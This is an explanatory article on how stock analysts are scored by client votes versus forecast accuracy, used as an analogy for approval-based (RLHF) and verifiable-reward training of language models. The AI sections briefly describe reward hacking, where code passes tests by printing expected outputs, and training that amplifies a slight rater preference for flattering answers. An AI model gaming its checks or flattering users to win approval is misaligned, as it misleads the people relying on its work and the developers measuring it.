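# Popularity votes and outcome-based scoring as training signals for AI systems

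## Two ways to score an adviser

People who take advice can score the adviser by how much they liked the advice or by how well it matched what happened later. An approval signal is a score based on people's preferences, whether they give it themselves, as a vote, a rating or a thumbs-up, or a model predicts it. An outcome signal is a score from comparing an answer with a fact that does not depend on the rater's opinion, such as a test result or a company's reported profit. Investors and the financial press have scored stock analysts both ways for decades. AI developers now do the same with language models, the systems behind chatbots, and use the scores for training as well as ranking.

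### One analyst, two scores

In 2010 fund managers ranked Toni Sacconaghi first in IT hardware for the ninth year running in the All-America Research Team poll. Sacconaghi covered computer makers for the brokerage Sanford C. Bernstein. "Nothing gets by Toni — absolutely nothing," one client said in the write-up in Institutional Investor's *Technology*.

Philip Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote about Apple for Fortune, scored analysts by their errors instead. Each quarter he collected forecasts of Apple's results from professionals and unpaid amateurs, many of them bloggers, and ranked everyone once Apple had reported. The January ranking, in *Apple’s blow-out quarter* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2011), was based on seven numbers, including revenue, earnings and unit sales. Sacconaghi came 30th, according to the table Fortune (2011) printed in April. The table also gave his forecast of $5.75 a share in earnings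 for the next quarter. Apple (2011) reported $6.40, so his forecast was about 10% too low. All 14 amateurs in the table came closer.

That looks worse for Sacconaghi than it was. Only one of the other 33 professionals beat $5.75, and he had filed his number on 2 March, weeks before most of the amateurs did. Elmer-DeWitt (2011) calculated in *Apple's 92% earnings windfall* that professionals as a group missed by 11% and amateurs by 2.5%. He ranked Sacconaghi in the middle on revenue and earnings together, up from near the bottom.

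His accuracy on Apple also varied a good deal over the years. Elmer-DeWitt (2009), in *Apple Q1 earnings*, named him one of the two worst forecasters of that quarter, while Peters (2018), in *Best and worst Apple analysts*, reported that he had the best earnings estimate of the field and made the contest's top ten for the first time. Yet he led his category in the votes every year from 2002 to 2014, according to Institutional Investor's *The 2014 All-America Research Team* (2014).

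One analyst's record on one company proves little, but Emery and Li found a wider pattern in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?* (2009). In the year after analysts won the poll, neither their earnings forecasts nor their recommendations differed significantly from those of analysts who had not won.

### What analysts sell, and how clients pay

Sacconaghi is a sell-side analyst, employed by a brokerage or bank to publish research on shares. His readers are on the buy side, which consists of fund managers and other institutional investors. Analysts forecast each company's earnings and recommend whether to buy, hold or sell its shares. Much of their work is never published. They take clients' calls and arrange for clients to meet the managers of the companies they cover, a service known as corporate access.

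In a passage carried by ThinkAdvisor (2017), the columnist Matt Levine offered two models of a stock analyst's job. In the first, analysts find out which shares will rise and tell their clients. In the second, they help clients meet company managers, and they give most companies good ratings so that the managers keep agreeing to the meetings. Clients in the second model don't much care about the ratings but value the meetings, because investors who get them tend to do better than investors who don't.

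The way clients pay fits the second model better than an outsider might expect. For most of the industry's history, nobody charged separately for research. According to the CFA Institute, brokers at first covered its cost from trading commissions, which worked while commissions were fixed at 20 to 30 cents a share. American regulators abolished fixed rates on 1 May 1975. Commissions then fell steeply, and brokerages made their analysts justify their pay by supporting the investment bankers, who collect fees from companies that issue shares. That gave analysts a reason to please the companies they were judging. In the early 2000s, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, exposed untruthful research at Merrill Lynch and other large firms.

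Commissions remained a main source of payment from investors. A fund manager divides them among brokers to pay for several services at once. IR Impact's *The fragmentation of equity research*, written soon after the financial crisis, lists these services as research, corporate access and access to share offerings, with trade execution usually ranked last. Many investment firms decide how to divide the commissions by holding a broker vote, an internal ballot on which brokers served them best.

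Green, Jame and colleagues (2011) matched records of institutional trades with data on investor conferences for 107 brokerages between 2004 and 2008. They found that conferences hosted by analysts increased a brokerage's revenue by an economically important amount. Broker votes also count in the public poll. According to the *FAQ Page* of Extel, which now runs the poll, each firm's vote is weighted by the commissions it pays or, in some surveys, by the assets it manages. Analysts who want to rise in the poll therefore have a reason to look after the clients who pay most.

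### Why the scores come apart

Raters often cannot check the answer. A fund manager who votes in a given year does not yet know how most of that year's long-range advice will turn out, and a chatbot user who asks a medical question usually doesn't know the answer. Waiting for the outcome is of limited help, because a single result depends a lot on luck. Bill Shope of Goldman Sachs came 12th in Elmer-DeWitt's January 2011 ranking and last in April's, so a client could have learned little about the next quarter from either ranking alone.

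Raters also value things other than correctness, often with good reason. One fund manager praised Sacconaghi's service in 2014, calling him "extremely responsive". In Extel's *A Resilient Year in America Equities Research* (2025), heads of US research still described the job as a "people business based on communication". Some of what clients want may work against accuracy. Fortune suggested that amateurs were freer to make higher forecasts for Apple because they had no clients who would be angry if the company failed to beat expectations. A professional with such clients has a reason to guess low. This motive is conjecture, but it fits the April table, where every professional forecast earnings below the actual figure.

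Outcome signals also have gaps, because whoever designs one must choose what to measure. In February 2010, Sacconaghi repeated his advice to own Apple, with the share at $195.96. By the end of August the price was $243.10, a gain of 24.1%. To a client who followed that advice, the recommendation mattered much more than an error in a quarterly profit forecast. Designers of accuracy rankings, such as those of StarMine, a company that scores analysts from their published numbers, must also choose what to measure, and their rankings leave out phone calls in which an analyst explains why a company's margins are falling.

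Something similar happens with language models. There is no answer key for an essay outline or a meal plan, as there is for a mathematics problem. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models on ordinary user requests, using predicted human preference as the score. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, they compared these with several similar models that other groups had trained mainly for mathematics. The mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average in tests of chat and creative writing.

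### How votes become a training signal

Most approval signals for AI start from pairs. A person sees two answers and picks one, since choosing is easier than giving a mark out of ten. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns many such choices into a strength score for each competitor. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the difference between two strengths matters, so adding the same amount to every competitor changes nothing. Arenas, websites where people vote between two anonymous AI answers, usually stretch the strengths onto the Elo scale familiar from chess. On that scale, for ratings A and B,

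P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64% of the votes. A lead of 200 gives 76%, and equal ratings give 50%. The formula can also predict contests that never took place. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should take 76% of the votes against C. This relies on the strong assumption that one number captures everything about a competitor. If A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, no set of ratings can fit the votes.

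To train a model, developers need a score for every new answer, and they cannot ask a person each time. They build a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. It uses the same formula with answers in place of competitors. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training adjusts these scores until the answers people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. It can then score answers that no person has read, but its predictions may be poor for kinds of answer that the raters never saw.

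Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this score to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In its basic form, as Bhaskar and colleagues set it out, the aim is simply the highest average reward. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Write p for the probability that the current model gives to an answer and p₀ for the probability that the starting model gave to it. Training then maximises the average of

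r(x, y) − β × log(p / p₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times likelier than it was at the start costs 2.3β. Without the penalty, the model could wander into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

Training a model to win approval may or may not improve its factual knowledge. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model, without letting it reason before answering. Its score on WildBench, a chat test scored from −100 to 100, rose from −10.6 to 33.2, but its score on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge that includes obscure facts, fell from 26.4 to 24.5. A Qwen model trained the same way improved on both tests, from −0.9 to 28.9 on WildBench and from 21.1 to 24.4 on PopQA.

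### How checked answers become a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same loop but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the share of problems the model gets right, so a model that solves 30 problems in 100 averages 0.3. When the answer is code, the checker usually runs it against a set of tests.

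Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but the basic reward depends only on the answer. It is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a muddled argument that ends in the correct number scores higher than a careful one with a slip in the last line. A single 0 also doesn't distinguish a hard problem from a bad attempt, which is one reason some training methods compare several attempts at the same problem.

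### Ranking finished models and training new ones

Developers and customers use both kinds of score to rank existing models. A flaw in the score misleads people who read the ranking, but it changes the models themselves only when developers train on the score. The general problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

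Even choosing among finished models applies a little of this pressure. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entered two identical copies of one model in Chatbot Arena, then the most influential arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margin of error, but a developer who published only the better score would gain 17 points from luck. The expected gain grows with the number of entries. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of two equal entries will on average score 0.56 standard deviations too high, and the best of ten about 1.5.

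Training searches much harder, and it can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose raters pick a flattering answer over a plain one 56% of the time. By the formulas above, that preference is worth about 42 points in an arena. A reward model that learns it exactly will score the flattering answer 0.24 higher. Suppose this reward is then used to train a language model that was equally likely to give either answer. At the best solution of the RLHF objective, the original probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a shared normalising factor. With β at 0.1, the model ends up giving the flattering answer about eleven times as often as the plain one. Doubling β reduces this to about three times. Real training stops short of the exact solution. The same effect would favour correct answers just as strongly if raters leaned towards correctness.

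A checker that is always right has no such bias for training to amplify. But real checkers make mistakes, and models learn to exploit them during training. If a set of tests accepts a program that just prints the expected outputs, that program gets the same score of 1 as a real solution, and it may be much easier to write. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

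## What investors' votes reward: the All-America Research Team

Institutional Investor magazine started the All-America Research Team, the poll that Toni Sacconaghi kept winning, in 1972. The poll is now called Extel. Each year fund managers and their in-house analysts vote for the best sell-side analysts in every industry. In the 1990s, the magazine asked voters to pick the analysts who had been "most helpful" to the voter's firm in researching American shares during the previous year, according to Groysberg, Healy and Maber's *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (2011). An analyst can be helpful and still be wrong about next quarter's earnings, so what the poll rewards depends on what voters count as help.

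### How the poll works

In the 2025 poll, 4,430 people at 1,705 investment firms voted, according to notes on Extel's methods published by Bank of America (2026). They ranked the best research firms in each sector and separately rated individual analysts at those firms. Extel then calculated each analyst's score from those ratings and the American commissions that each voter's firm pays. Ratings run from 1 to 5 in Extel's European and Asian polls, and the American poll appears to use the same scale, since banks ask for five stars.

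Weighting ratings by commissions can rank an analyst with one lukewarm large client above a rival with five delighted small ones. Suppose the score multiplies the rating by the commissions in millions of dollars. One firm that pays $20 million and gives an analyst three stars adds 60 points. Five firms that pay $2 million each and give the rival five stars add only 50 points in total.

To appear on the ballot, analysts must have published research during the polling period. Winners in the industry sectors also need a minimum number of votes and certification under Regulation AC, an American rule that makes analysts vouch that their reports reflect their own views. Extel names a first, second and third place in each sector. Anyone whose score falls within 35% of the third-place score is a runner-up, so if third place scores 12 points, a runner-up needs at least 7.8. Voters sign up with a professional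 email address, and Extel checks for duplicates. Analysts never learn who voted for them, although they can see the voters' regions and the sizes of their firms.

The poll used to weight each firm's votes by the assets the firm managed. It now weights them by commissions, which Extel says better reflects how investors value and reward research, and the 2025 poll was the seventh since the switch. The change shifted influence from large funds that rarely trade to smaller ones that trade a lot through brokers. The poll has also moved closer to the private broker votes that investment firms use to divide money among brokers. A firm can submit its broker vote as its ballot, and Extel converts it into poll votes, so the public ranking is partly compiled from those private votes. Firms that submit one central ballot can see the full results and name as many analysts as they like.

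Extel tells analysts who want to rank higher to work on their research quality, their relationships with investors and their visibility with companies. It doesn't list accuracy separately, though accuracy may be part of research quality.

Banks also ask for votes. Wells Fargo's *2026 Extel All-America Research Survey* (2026) is a web page with a "Vote now" button, a guide to voting and a list of 48 sectors in which the bank asks clients to vote for it. The bank tells clients that "your five-star vote" will help to recognise its research, sales and corporate access teams. It promises insight, timeliness and expertise, but the page gives no record of past forecasts. The request is open and proper, but it asks for a particular answer from clients who also depend on the bank for calls and meetings. Extel sells banks a service called Tracker, which shows them where their votes are coming from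 while the polls are open.

### What voters and analysts say counts

Voters have given fairly consistent reasons for their choices. *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?* (Jung, Lu and Wu, 2019) draws on a 2011 review by the accounting researcher Mark Bradshaw, in which industry knowledge, professionalism, accessibility, access to management and special services ranked highest. Written reports, stock recommendations and earnings forecasts ranked somewhat lower. The list is 15 years old and predates the switch to commission weighting, but a large survey of analysts in 2013 gave much the same order.

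For *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) emailed a survey in January 2013 to 3,341 analysts who had recently published research. They promised to give up to $10,000 to charity, depending on how many replied, and 365 did. Some analysts received questions about earnings forecasts, and the others received matching questions about stock recommendations. Eighteen also gave interviews.

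The analysts rated nine possible influences on their pay. Industry knowledge came first, followed by their standing in rankings or broker votes. Professional integrity and accessibility to clients also rated highly. Good relations with the managers of the companies they covered mattered significantly more than profitable recommendations, and accurate and timely earnings forecasts came last. Brown and colleagues found that forecasts and recommendations still had some bearing on pay, but less than the other influences.

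Only 11% of the analysts replied, and people like to think well of their own work, so the high marks for knowledge and integrity are somewhat suspect. The low mark for accuracy is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter professional forecasters.

The answers about careers were even more lopsided. Of the analysts surveyed, 82.7% called broker or client votes very important for their advancement, while 37.3% said the same of the Institutional Investor ranking. They gave even lower ratings to the rankings from The Wall Street Journal, StarMine and Zacks, which score analysts on measured results. One analyst had expected success in the industry to depend on stock picks but found that a lot of it came down to "What are your broker votes?" Another said broker votes decided a quarter of the firm's bonus pool.

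The public ranking brought in money less directly. Interviewees described it as "your external stamp of approval" and as a way to build a personal brand. Ranked analysts could threaten to leave, because other banks would hire them. One interviewee remembered a former employer that gave ranked analysts better offices as well as better pay. The ranking also helped analysts get access to companies. Clients vote partly for that access, so a high place in one year's poll probably helps an analyst win the next.

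### Access and the price of a sell rating

Nearly all the analysts in the survey spoke directly with the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company they covered at least once a year, and 53% did so five times or more. This is slightly surprising because Regulation FD, an American rule from October 2000, bars companies from giving important news to favoured investors or analysts first. Analysts found private phone calls the most useful form of contact with management. On these calls they could ask about details, and some tried to read the managers' tone. One brokerage had brought in an FBI profiler to teach its staff to recognise when executives were lying or uncomfortable.

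One analyst told Brown and colleagues that investors listened at once if an analyst could mention half an hour on the phone with senior management. Investors also wanted to meet the managers themselves, at conferences or on roadshows (tours on which executives visit investors), and another analyst said that "clients pay a boat load for that access."

But the company controls the access and can withdraw it. One company cancelled an analyst's roadshow immediately after the analyst lowered the rating on its shares. Another interviewee said that a company with a sell rating would not come to the analyst's conference or spend three days in New York meeting clients. Several thought that junior analysts had the most to fear because they are less able to produce research without the company's help.

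Brown and colleagues asked about the likely consequences of a recommendation well below those of other analysts. The two that stood out were that clients would find the analyst more credible and that the company would cut back the analyst's access to its managers. Lower pay and worse chances of promotion were among the least likely. An analyst may therefore lose votes and commissions over an honest sell rating even if nobody means to punish it. Clients may respect the rating but favor another analyst who can still arrange meetings with the company's managers.

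About 24% of the analysts had also felt pressure from their own research managers to lower an earnings forecast, while 17% had felt pressure to raise one. For recommendations, 24% had felt pressure to go higher and 15% to go lower. A company's managers would probably want both a low forecast, which is easy to beat, and a favourable rating. The figures lend some support to the suspicion that professionals guessed low on Apple to avoid disappointing anyone, although most analysts reported no pressure of either kind.

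### What one bank paid for

Analysts may be wrong about why they earn what they earn. Groysberg and colleagues could check this using pay records from 1988 to 2005 that a leading Wall Street bank gave them. In 2005 dollars, the median analyst there earned about $398,000 in 1994, $1.15 million in 2001 and $648,000 in 2005. Nearly all of the swing came from bonuses, which peaked at 84% of pay in 2002, so analysts' pay depended far more on what the bank rewarded with bonuses than on their salaries.

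The main analysis covers 1994 to 2005. It relates the logarithm of each analyst's pay to several possible causes at once, including poll results, investment banking fees, experience and forecast accuracy. The coefficient for analysts whom Institutional Investor had named, in the top three or as runners-up, was 0.476. This means they earned e^0.476, or about 1.61, times as much as comparable colleagues, which is about 61% more.

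A pay gap between analysts with and without the title might reflect talent that the researchers couldn't measure, so they also tracked how individual analysts' pay changed when they gained or lost the title.

| Possible influence on pay | Difference between analysts | Change for the same analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the Institutional Investor poll | 61% | 16% |
| Star stock-picker in The Wall Street Journal | 23% | 11% |
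| Each $1 million in share-issue fees from covered companies | 7% | 6% |
| Accuracy of earnings forecasts | no significant link | no significant link |

The drop from 61% to 16% suggests that talent explains part of the larger figure. The drop may also reflect a premium for analysts who win year after year, which a comparison over time hardly picks up because they seldom lose their place.

Votes mattered more to analysts' pay than the title itself. For 1996 to 2002, the researchers had vote counts that the magazine sold to banks but didn't print. Going from no votes to a place on the published list was associated with a 63% rise in pay. Analysts who went from no votes to five or more but missed the list gained 46%, while one to four votes brought no significant rise. Once the researchers accounted for the number of votes, appearing in the magazine made no detectable difference to pay.

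So the bank was not paying mainly for fame. It had its own client votes, which agreed closely with the public poll. In 2005, eight of the ten analysts with the most client votes also had a place in the public poll, and none of the bottom ten did. Managers at the bank preferred client votes to commissions on the stocks an analyst covered as a measure of performance, because a client might follow good advice to keep a share, which produces no trade, and reward the bank with business in another share.

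Analysts earned little extra for good stock-picking unless it was publicized. The researchers estimate that an analyst whose buy recommendations had returned 30% earned about 2% more for that performance, whereas appearing in The Wall Street Journal's list of star stock-pickers raised pay by 16%. The larger raise came in the year the list was published, after the year in which the analyst had picked the shares.

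### Accuracy as a floor

Groysberg and colleagues checked whether their method had hidden a link between pay and forecast accuracy. They measured errors in four additional ways, with both annual and quarterly forecasts, removed other influences that might have been hiding the effect, and used all 18 years of data, but still found no significant link. Pay could not have rewarded accuracy if the bank's analysts were all about equally accurate, but their accuracy varied almost as much as in the profession at large. Records from another large bank, for 1988 to 1993, gave similar results.

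The bank's research department had an evaluation booklet for 2005 that counted client meetings, of which the average analyst held 140 that year, along with marketing events, company visits, published notes and forecast revisions. It also tracked the returns on buy recommendations, but not forecast accuracy. "I don't think it is any kind of acid test," the research director said of forecast accuracy. On this view, an analyst is good if clients pay for their services, whether or not their earnings and share price forecasts are right.

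Yet in their last full year, the analysts who left had made larger forecast errors than other analysts covering the same companies, and larger errors than their colleagues at the bank. The researchers treated these analysts as fired because they had moved to a less prestigious broker or disappeared from I/B/E/S, the main database of forecasts.

Economists call such an arrangement a Mirrlees contract, after James Mirrlees. Pay stays flat across the normal range of results, and a very bad result brings a severe penalty. If three analysts' forecasts miss by 3%, 6% and 25%, the first two keep their jobs, and investors' votes and banking fees decide which of them gets the larger bonus. The third may be fired. Analysts therefore have good reason to avoid very large errors, but little reason to spend another week cutting an error from 6% to 3% when they could call a dozen clients in that time.

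Analysts therefore need a minimum of accuracy to keep their positions, and votes help to determine how much they earn beyond that. The evidence on keeping positions is weaker than the evidence on pay, because the researchers saw only where analysts went and had to guess why. An analyst who was already leaving might have stopped taking care over forecasts. The pay records also end in 2005 and come from large banks that earned a lot from share issues, so smaller brokers may pay differently. But the analysts surveyed by Brown and colleagues in 2013 worked at many firms, and they also ranked accuracy last among the influences on their pay.

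### What winning does to forecasts

The findings so far show what correlates with votes. The effect of winning on an analyst is harder to measure, because winners differ from other analysts in many ways before they win. To reduce this problem, Jung and colleagues compared analysts in third place with the runners-up directly below them.

They obtained the scores behind the published rankings for 2001 to 2014, covering 849 contests. Votes were still weighted by assets in those years. People in the industry generally treat the top three as All-Stars, a narrower group than the one in the pay study. The typical third-placed analyst beat the fourth by only 1.3 points, on a scale that usually ran from 0 to 40. With a margin this small, chance must often decide who gets the title. If analysts who narrowly won the title and those who narrowly missed it forecast alike before the result and differently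 afterwards, the title is the most likely cause. This method is called a regression-discontinuity design.

In the year before the ranking, the analysts in close pairs did not differ significantly in the optimism, accuracy, boldness or frequency of their forecasts, but afterward they did. The researchers measured optimism by subtracting a company's actual earnings per share from the forecast, so a positive number means the analyst guessed too high. In close pairs, the new All-Stars' forecasts were 16.6 cents higher on this measure than those of the runners-up. That is a big shift, given that both groups had been guessing roughly 20 cents too high before the ranking. With all pairs included, the gap shrank to 8.6 cents, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

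The winners became less accurate as well as more optimistic. Their absolute errors, which ignore whether a forecast was too high or too low, were 11.4 cents larger than the runners-up's. Greater optimism does not always make a forecast less accurate. If most analysts forecast 50 cents and the All-Star forecasts 55, the All-Star is closer whenever the company earns 53 cents or more. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on optimism, since the researchers report the accuracy result for only four of their eight versions of the test. Winners also strayed further from the consensus and issued forecasts more often, and share prices moved more when they changed their minds.

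Jung and colleagues suggest that the All-Star title makes analysts more optimistic by giving them reputation to spare. On their account, analysts always have some reason to be optimistic, because good news generates more trading. Any client can buy a share that an analyst likes, but usually only those who already own it can sell. Concern for reputation limits this optimism, since investors stop trusting an analyst who keeps guessing too high, but a new All-Star can risk losing some reputation. The effect was stronger among analysts who had been All-Stars before, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. An immediate pay rise is a less likely explanation. At the bank that Groysberg and colleagues studied, pay rose with each rank within the top three, but analysts in third place did not earn significantly more than runners-up.

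*Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* (Lü, Xuan and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the study with Yuhai Xuan as a fourth author, reached similar conclusions. It found that winning made analysts more optimistic in their recommendations as well as their forecasts. Winners also got higher priority on companies' earnings calls and went on to better careers. *Management Science* published the work in 2025.

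The design depends on analysts not knowing how close they are to third place. If they knew, the most eager could make an extra effort to reach it, and the two groups would no longer be alike. Institutional Investor's representative and several analysts assured the researchers that nobody knew the scores in advance, and the scores showed no sign of such efforts. Anyone who repeats the study on recent polls will have to check this again, because banks can now buy information about their votes during voting.

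### Access, service and persuasion

Besides correct forecasts, a vote for an analyst may reward access, service or persuasion, which are not equally valuable to clients. Analysts provide access to a company's managers by passing on impressions from a phone call or bringing the client to a meeting. Service is work done directly for clients, such as returning calls quickly, explaining how an industry makes its money or building a spreadsheet on request. Persuasion is whatever wins the client's approval without making the client better informed, such as a confident manner or a well-timed request for five stars.

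Of the things investors' votes reward, service is the easiest to defend. Fund managers make their own decisions, and many probably want an expert to argue with more than they want another forecast. This may be why industry knowledge ranks first with both voters and analysts. Clients can also judge service fairly well at the time. A client who asks how a chipmaker prices its products will know by the end of the call whether the answer was useful, even if the analyst's profit forecast later proves wrong. A vote is therefore a sensible measure of service, while an accuracy score would miss most of what the client bought.

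A client may reasonably pay for access as well, but this does some harm to other people. In Matt Levine's account of the job, fund managers who come for the meetings can ignore a friendly rating. A small investor who reads the same rating may take it at face value and has no vote in the poll. One analyst told Brown and colleagues that most of the profession was "worried more about what management thinks of them" than about doing a good job for investors.

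Nobody has a good reason to reward persuasion. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, and the evidence that it wins votes is indirect. Wells Fargo presumably asks for five stars because asking sometimes works. The bank in the pay study paid much more for a printed award than for the stock-picking behind it, which shows that recognition has value of its own, though the bank was paying as an employer, not voting. New All-Stars may make bolder forecasts to get noticed or because they are more confident.

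During a call, a client often can't tell persuasion from service. A clear, assured explanation of why margins will rise sounds much the same whether or not the analyst has done the work. One remedy would be to ask clients about each thing separately, and Extel already does part of this by holding votes on brokers' sales and corporate access teams. Clients can use those votes to reward a well-run conference, but they can still give a high rating to the analyst who got the chief executive to come.

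## What accuracy rankings reward: StarMine and The Wall Street Journal

The compilers of an accuracy ranking compare each analyst's published forecasts or recommendations with what happened and add up the results, so asking clients for five stars doesn't improve an analyst's rank. The Wall Street Journal started such a ranking in 1993, and StarMine followed in 1998.

According to Refinitiv (2021), a later owner of StarMine, the company grew out of its founder's surprise at analysts' forecasts for the computer maker Dell. Their estimates of the next year's earnings ran from $1.98 to $4.14 a share. The industry called their average, about $3.00, the "consensus". The founder thought the average would be more useful if it gave more weight to analysts who had been accurate before. For instance, if the analyst at $4.14 had three times the weight of the one at $1.98, the average of those two would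 be $3.60 instead of $3.06. To set such weights, StarMine first had to score the analysts.

### Scoring earnings forecasts

One of StarMine's two award categories, Top Earnings Estimators, was for the accuracy and timing of earnings forecasts. Each day, StarMine scored every analyst on every company the analyst covered. The score depended on the analyst's error, the errors of other analysts, how widely those errors varied, the date of the forecast and the size of the company's actual earnings. StarMine then combined each analyst's scores within an industry and named the top three analysts.

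In the 2007 StarMine awards for Hong Kong and China, an analyst's score on a single company ran from 0 to 100, with 50 for the average analyst, according to the South China Morning Post's *StarMine awards rank analysts against their peers*. To score above 50, an analyst had to be more accurate than the others and also clearly different from them. Suppose nine analysts forecast earnings of $1.00 a share and a tenth forecasts $1.10. If the company earns $1.00, the nine are exactly right, but none stands out. If it earns $1.08, the tenth analyst gets a high score despite missing by two cents.

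This is sensible to measure because share prices usually reflect the consensus already, so an investor gains little from an analyst who repeats it, even when it is accurate. But the rule also gives analysts a reason to make bold forecasts, since nobody can rank first by agreeing with everyone else. An analyst with little reputation to lose may find an unusual forecast worth the risk.

### Scoring stock picks

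For its other category, Top Stock Pickers, StarMine built an imaginary portfolio from each analyst's recommendations. It updated the portfolio every month and whenever the analyst changed a rating or started or stopped covering a company. It then subtracted the industry's return, with each company weighted by its market value, from the portfolio's return. If an analyst's portfolio gained 18% while the industry gained 12%, the analyst's score was 6 points.

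Analysts normally had to cover at least five shares in the industry throughout the year, and they had to beat the industry's return. They also needed at least three stars on a second rating, which compared their results with a benchmark made from the shares they covered. Mondo Visione reported that StarMine was already using this approach in its 2002 awards.

The Journal's ranking, called "Best on the Street" from about 2000, used much shorter periods. *Star sell-side analysts listed by Institutional Investor, The Wall Street Journal* (Kucheev, Ruiz and Sorensson, 2015) describes the score as the sum of a year's one-day returns. Each return was what an investor would have made by acting the day before a recommendation came out and closing the position at the end of the announcement day. FactSet (2012), which supplied the data for that year's edition, said more loosely that the score depended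 on how many companies' shares an analyst covered and on the total return of those shares. The Journal named 132 winners that year, three in each of 44 industries, from more than 2,000 analysts.

### What the formulas reward besides skill

The one-day rule favours recommendations issued on the day of a sharp price move. If a company reports excellent results in the morning and its shares jump 12%, an analyst who raises the rating to "buy" that afternoon gets credit for the full 12%, although no client could have earned it by following the advice. A rival who made the same call a week earlier, on a day when the shares rose 1%, gets credit for only 1%. Kucheev and colleagues point out both problems, citing a 2013 paper by Yaros and Imielinski for the first.

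Fame can also raise a one-day score. Emery and Li found that recognition mattered more than performance in determining who joined the Journal's list, as well as who won the Institutional Investor poll, even though the Journal didn't ask anyone's opinion. Investors may rush to follow well-known analysts, which moves the price that day and improves the analysts' scores. If so, the Journal's scores partly measured how much the market trusted each analyst. Among analysts already on the list, however, only the performance of their recommendations predicted whether they would stay.

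StarMine's portfolios ran for a whole year, so the timing of a single announcement mattered less. But under the industry benchmark, an analyst's result depended heavily on whether they covered the largest companies. Suppose one giant makes up 60% of an industry's market value and gains 40%, while the other companies gain 5% on average. The industry's return is then 26%. An analyst who rates the giant a buy has a good chance of beating that, while one who covers only the smaller companies probably won't, even with the best picks among them. In a year when the giant does badly, analysts who don't cover it have the advantage. The second rating, which compared analysts' results with the shares they covered, excluded some who merely covered the right company. But StarMine used it only as a minimum requirement, and still ranked those who met it by how far they beat the industry.

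Adding up returns also favours analysts who make many recommendations. Forty recommendations that each gain 0.5% total 20 points, while five that each gain 3% total 15. Stock Analysis' current ranking, *Top Wall Street Analysts*, explicitly gives analysts a higher score for issuing more ratings. This is partly justified, because a long record is less likely to be good by chance.

### How an objective score selects for luck

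Chance has a large effect on any ranking based on a year of share prices. In 2012 the Journal had roughly 45 analysts for each industry. If all 45 were equally skilled, the best would score about 2.2 standard deviations above the average by luck alone, even with real returns and correctly calculated scores. The best of several identical entries in Chatbot Arena would also come out ahead by luck.

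How far a winner should expect to fall back depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from skill. Suppose an analyst's score is skill plus luck, and luck starts afresh each year. The best guess for next year's lead over the average is

this year's lead × S² / (S² + L²)

where S is the standard deviation of skill among analysts and L is the standard deviation of luck. If S is 2 percentage points and L is 6, the fraction is 4/40, or 0.1. An analyst who was 15 points ahead this year should expect to be only 1.5 points ahead next year. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The winners don't have to become lazy or unlucky for it to happen, because they only have to stop being unusually lucky.

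A longer record raises the fraction. If the ranking averages four years of results, L² shrinks to a quarter and the fraction becomes 4/13, or about 0.31. But a ranking based on four years of results will be slow to reflect that a new analyst is good or that an old one has stopped trying.

Earnings forecasts probably involve less luck than stock picks. An analyst who follows ten companies gets 40 quarterly results a year, each of which can be checked directly against a forecast. Stock picks are judged by the share's return, which also depends on takeovers, interest rates and investor sentiment. The 40 results aren't independent, since a bad quarter for one chipmaker is often a bad quarter for the others, but StarMine compared analysts with others forecasting the same companies, which removes much of the luck they share. Kucheev and colleagues cite a study by Kerl and Ohlert, which found that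 StarMine's winners still made more accurate earnings forecasts than other analysts in the year after their award, but that their share-price targets were no better.

### Did the winners do better afterwards?

Researchers disagree about whether rankings identify analysts who make better recommendations. Emery and Li used data from 1993 to 2005, covering 5,941 analysts according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013). They found that the poll's winners were no better than other analysts, and that the Journal's winners made significantly worse recommendations than unranked analysts in the year after they won.

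Regression to the mean doesn't fully explain the poor results of the Journal's winners. If the ranking measured any skill, winners should still be at least average once their luck ends. To do worse than average, they would have to differ from other analysts in some harmful way. Perhaps a one-day score selects analysts who chase sharp price moves that later reverse. The result may also be specific to the period studied, since Kucheev and colleagues did not find it in later data.

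Leone and Wu studied recommendations from 1991 to 2000 and found that the poll winners' picks did better both before and after the vote. They attributed this to ability. But they measured short-run price reactions, so an analyst might have scored well because investors followed the advice, whether or not it was right.

Fang and Yasuda (2013), in *Are Stars’ Opinions Worth More?*, tried to separate these possibilities. Using 392,711 recommendations from late 1993 to 2009, they simulated investing one dollar in each new recommendation for 30 days. They compared the returns on poll winners' portfolios with those of other analysts, adjusting for market movements and other known influences.

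Large clients often heard about recommendations a day early. Investors with this early access earned about 2.8% a month from the winners' buy recommendations and about 2.2% from those of other analysts. The gap was also about 0.6 points for sell recommendations. Investors without early access gained less from the winners, about 0.3 points a month, and only from the buy recommendations of analysts in first or second place.

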